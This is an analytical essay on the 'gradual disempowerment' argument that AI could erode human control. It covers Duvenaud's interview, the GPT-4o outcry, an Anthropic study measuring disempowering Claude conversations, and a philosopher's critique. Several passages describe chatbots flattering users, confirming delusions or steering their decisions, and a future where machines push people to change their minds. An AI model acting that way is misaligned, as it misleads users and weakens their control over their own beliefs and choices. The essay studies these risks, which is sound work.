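In May 2025 Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, made the argument in a *Guardian* essay titled "Better at everything: how AI could make human beings irrelevant". According to *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, a summary from his university's Schwartz Reisman Institute, he points to AI-generated content that people can't tell from human work, AI doctors that get higher ratings for bedside manner, and assistants that offer company around the clock. The summary mentions neither feeds nor workplace software. In each of its examples a machine does something that a person would otherwise have done, and a feed would fit awkwardly among them because it mostly chooses among things that people made.

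One of Duvenaud's predictions comes close to algorithmic management. He expects that more and more of people's jobs "will consist of accepting suggestions from reliable, charming and eager-to-please AI assistants". Uber also steers its drivers with suggestions, but those serve Uber, while the office worker in Duvenaud's example loses control by gradually ceasing to disagree with an assistant that is eager to please. Duvenaud describes this happening alongside job losses, as companies freeze hiring because they expect next year's AI to be better.

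The peer-reviewed version of the paper followed in July, and the claim about bad incentives is worded differently in its abstract. In January, Kulveit and colleagues wrote that, to the extent that societal systems reward outcomes people don't want, AIs "may optimize for those outcomes more aggressively", which could be true even of a society with no bad incentives. In July they wrote that AI "may amplify existing misalignments with human preferences", which implies that some bad incentives already exist. Engagement-driven feeds are an obvious candidate, but neither the abstract nor the summary for lay readers mentions them or any workplace software. The lay summary covers only the replacement of people in labour, decision making, art and companionship.

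### Clickbait

Duvenaud gave an answer the following month, in an interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Wiblin asked how economic or cultural forces already push people towards bad outcomes, and Duvenaud offered the "simple example" of clickbait and short videos. Viewers may realise they are wasting their time and regret it. The people who make the videos also know what they are doing, but they lose views if they switch to long educational material. Giving each of them an aligned AI, one that faithfully serves its user, would not help, because the market would still reward the same content.

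To see why, suppose two channels share an audience that watches 12 hours a week. If both post lessons or both post quarrels, each gets 6 hours. If one posts a lesson and the other a quarrel, the quarrel gets 9 hours and the lesson 3. A channel therefore gains 3 hours by posting the quarrel, whatever its rival does. A perfectly loyal AI adviser would recommend the quarrel to both, and each would get 6 hours, the same as if both had posted lessons. Neither would lose any hours if they agreed to post lessons, but each would be tempted to break the agreement. If quarrels also made people watch longer overall, the platform would have its own reason to dislike the agreement.

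The argument is weaker on the viewers' side. A viewer who regrets watching clickbait can stop without anyone else's cooperation, and a loyal AI could filter the feed or enforce a time limit. Most people who were offered app limits in the phone-use experiment used them, so many would probably accept the help. Duvenaud calls aligned AI advice the biggest reason for hope, partly because it could help people choose better culture. He says it might fall short because people can all see a bad outcome coming and still fail to coordinate, as before a world war, and because governments or companies may not let the public have AI that is fully loyal to its users. The second worry applies readily to a platform that earns money from attention, though the researchers who rearranged feeds with a browser extension did so without the platforms' permission.

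Wiblin compared clickbait with addictive drugs, where some businesses profit from treating addiction and others from creating it. Duvenaud agreed, and said that more optimisation under current incentives would probably be bad in many ways. But he said aligned AI would also make it easier to see problems and coordinate against them, and he thinks it is unclear which effect will be stronger. His view is more tentative than the January paper's claim about addictive content, which gives no citation.

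Duvenaud blames the market and doesn't mention ranking algorithms, although on most video platforms an algorithm strongly influences who gets views. His example would apply nearly as well to tabloid newspapers. It explains why competition can produce things that nobody endorses, and he gave other examples, such as companies that grow more bureaucratic while everyone watches.

### Work and being needed

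Duvenaud doesn't mention gig work or software that manages workers in the interview. When he discusses work, he talks almost entirely about machines replacing people. He describes people becoming unemployable because machines are cheaper and more reliable, to the point where putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation looks irresponsible.

Duvenaud's reasoning about governments suggests why work managed by algorithms might not interest him much. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says, adding that he wouldn't be very scared of a machine government if people were still indispensable in some important roles. The same should hold for a machine manager. Uber still needs its drivers, and on his account that limits how badly they can be treated. This protection may be weak, since he also says that even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers.

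Drivers do appear in the interview, as protesters. During the Covid pandemic, Canadian truckers who objected to a vaccine requirement for crossing the American border drove to the capital and honked for weeks. Duvenaud argues that in future nobody will have a big truck to do this with. Self-driving trucks would remove the truckers' leverage. Software that only dispatched them and timed their deliveries might make a protest easier to detect or punish, but they would still have their trucks.

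### GPT-4o and Davidson's objection

Duvenaud told Wiblin that gradual disempowerment is happening "in a few small ways already", though he expects a faster loss of power, such as a coup, would probably follow. When Wiblin asked for the best examples of cultural disempowerment so far, Duvenaud chose the outcry over GPT-4o rather than returning to clickbait. OpenAI had tried to retire this ChatGPT model a couple of weeks earlier, when it released GPT-5. Many users had formed intense relationships with the old model, and OpenAI brought it back in response to the outcry. Duvenaud described this as an emergent culture that nobody in particular had wanted and that directed real resources towards an AI.

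Wiblin said he didn't see how this was disempowerment. Duvenaud first suggested that it better illustrated how people will campaign on behalf of AIs, then conceded that it wasn't disempowerment "in itself", because people wanted more GPT-4o and got it. He could have added that it was an example of explicit alignment working, since customers complained and a company changed its plans. He worries about a later stage, in which people make fewer of the decisions and their wishes have less effect on which models survive.

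The choice resembles the January paper's use of Sydney. Both times, the authors wanted an early case of cultural change and picked a chatbot persona that people had helped to preserve.

Wiblin then raised an objection from Tom Davidson, a researcher who had written a response to the paper. Davidson argued that AI may come to write better books and make better films than people, but that people's preferences will still determine what gets made as long as they have most of the money to spend. If Davidson is right, people would lose control of culture only after losing their economic power, and cultural disempowerment would not be much of a separate danger.

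Duvenaud accepted much of this. He said that there will be a niche for the culture people want as long as they have resources, and that it might last indefinitely if property rights hold. But he expects the niche to become tiny next to a much larger and faster world of machines dealing with machines, which could run over it "in a million different ways". He also thinks culture could be a means of taking control from people, as well as a result of their losing it. As long as people have votes or vetoes that matter, he expects strong selection for machines that can change people's minds.

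Clickbait fits Davidson's prediction, because human attention determines what gets made. But this kind of influence may be worth less than he implies. Viewers steer culture by what they watch, including what they later regret watching, and advertisers rather than viewers fund free platforms. So people could remain the main consumers and still get a culture they wouldn't choose on reflection.

Clickbait gives little support to Duvenaud's reply, however. The people who make it and watch it are in the same human market, and that market is not a small niche. His prediction would need evidence that machines were producing culture for other machines, and that this was crowding out what people wanted.

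### The Gradual Disempowerment Index

Duvenaud also said that Turan, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, was working with Kulveit and others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index, intended to make such claims measurable. At that stage they were trying to write precise questions about the loss of human influence, so that experts and skilled forecasters could assign probabilities to them. The index was not yet a set of measurements. Duvenaud said he was doing little of the work himself.

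The questions are hard to write. Duvenaud had suggested tracking rates of sexually transmitted disease, because a steep fall might mean that people had withdrawn into virtual reality and stopped meeting one another, but it might equally mean that public health had improved. The share of GDP going to humans seems like a more direct measure, but he expects political fights over who counts as human, and the winners would also change the statistic. Good news can also mislead, just as daily feeding gives a turkey growing evidence that the farmer who will slaughter it is on its side.

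Data on recommender feeds and algorithmic management would be similarly hard to interpret in an index. An increase in hours of video watched could reflect better videos or weaker self-control. In the OECD survey, most managers who used the software said it had improved their decisions, but they may be gaining control or beginning to hand it over. Wiblin made the same point about AI tools in general, which he said could empower people at first and disempower them later.

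### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In January 2026, Douglas and Duvenaud contributed to an empirical study with two researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. The study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

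The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". Its grades were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's delusion that the government is plotting against them, or a user might hand over decisions across many areas of life. The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened, such as a user who sent a message Claude had written and came back to say "it wasn't me".

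They gauged users' opinions from a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Ratings where potential was moderate or severe | Ratings where there were signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% | Above average | Above average |
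| Value judgements | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% | Above average | Well below average |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk also varies by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

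The ratings are the part most relevant to feeds. A thumbs up is an immediate signal, like a click, and a company can train a system on either. But a thumbs up records what someone thought rather than just what they did, so it is closer to the answers users gave in the Twitter audit. Those answers exposed a problem with political tweets that engagement had hidden. Ratings of Claude can instead hide the problem, because someone whose false belief Claude has just confirmed is likely to be pleased. Users gave low ratings when they had come to regret an action, so ratings do reveal harm that people notice, but they are much less useful when the harm is that people fail to notice something, such as a false belief.

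The comparison is limited because the people who leave ratings are not typical users. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more challenging answer. The share of rated conversations with at least moderate disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of person who leaves feedback had changed.

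They also ran an experiment that comes close to testing the claim that AI follows bad incentives more effectively. Developers often train a chatbot with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, much as a recommender predicts what they will click on. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, generated 32 answers to each, and used a preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger groups. The larger the group, the more strongly the selection favours whatever the model scores highly. The share of disempowering answers barely changed as the groups grew, whereas it should have risen if the model scored such answers more highly.

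So the incentive that appears in users' ratings did not carry over strongly into this preference model, which Anthropic trained to be honest and harmless as well as helpful. That is mildly encouraging, though the model didn't reliably discourage disempowering answers. A company that trained on user approval alone might get a worse result.

Sharma and colleagues connect their work to gradual disempowerment through competition. People will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If those teams do better work but their output reflects their human members' values less faithfully, important economic and cultural work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it. This could happen without anyone first losing a job, and it is closer to Duvenaud's worker with the charming assistant than to a driver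 with an app. Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, a prisoner who sees the situation clearly and acts on their own values is not situationally disempowered. The same would be true of a driver who understands Uber's terms, dislikes them and drives anyway. Hiding what passengers paid makes the terms harder to understand, but low pay and a lack of alternatives would not count as situational disempowerment.

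### Jedlička's critique

In August 2026 Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, published *Why do we need social singularity?*, which argues that Kulveit and his co-authors, along with the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, treat society as a largely passive recipient of AI. In his view, they describe only feedback loops that make the danger worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812. He also expects countries with different institutions to follow different paths. His "social singularity" is the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development.

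Jedlička does not discuss recommender systems or algorithmic management. He mentions optimisation for engagement once, as a reason why chatbots may flatter users and reinforce harmful beliefs. Recommender systems and algorithmic management would both have supported his argument, because each has provoked the kind of resistance he describes, including the court cases against Meta, Google and Uber.

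Jedlička overstates his case when he says that all the feedback in the January paper is reinforcing. Its passage on societies developing "antibodies" to new technologies describes feedback that slows a harm. Duvenaud also doesn't expect the public to be passive. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he predicts that unemployed people will have far more time for activism, and that governments will restrict their freedoms partly for that reason. He also anticipates the pro-AI movement that Jedlička imagines, and the GPT-4o campaign looks like a small early version of it.

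They disagree mainly about whether people would resist soon enough and still have leverage when they did. The example of social media suggests that resistance can take well over a decade to develop. Jedlička replies that ideologies can spread quickly even when their causes grow slowly, and that the workers now under threat are often highly skilled and better placed to organise. He cites the Hollywood writers, who struck in 2023 and won rules on the use of AI. But the studios still needed their writers, and "Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that this need will disappear.
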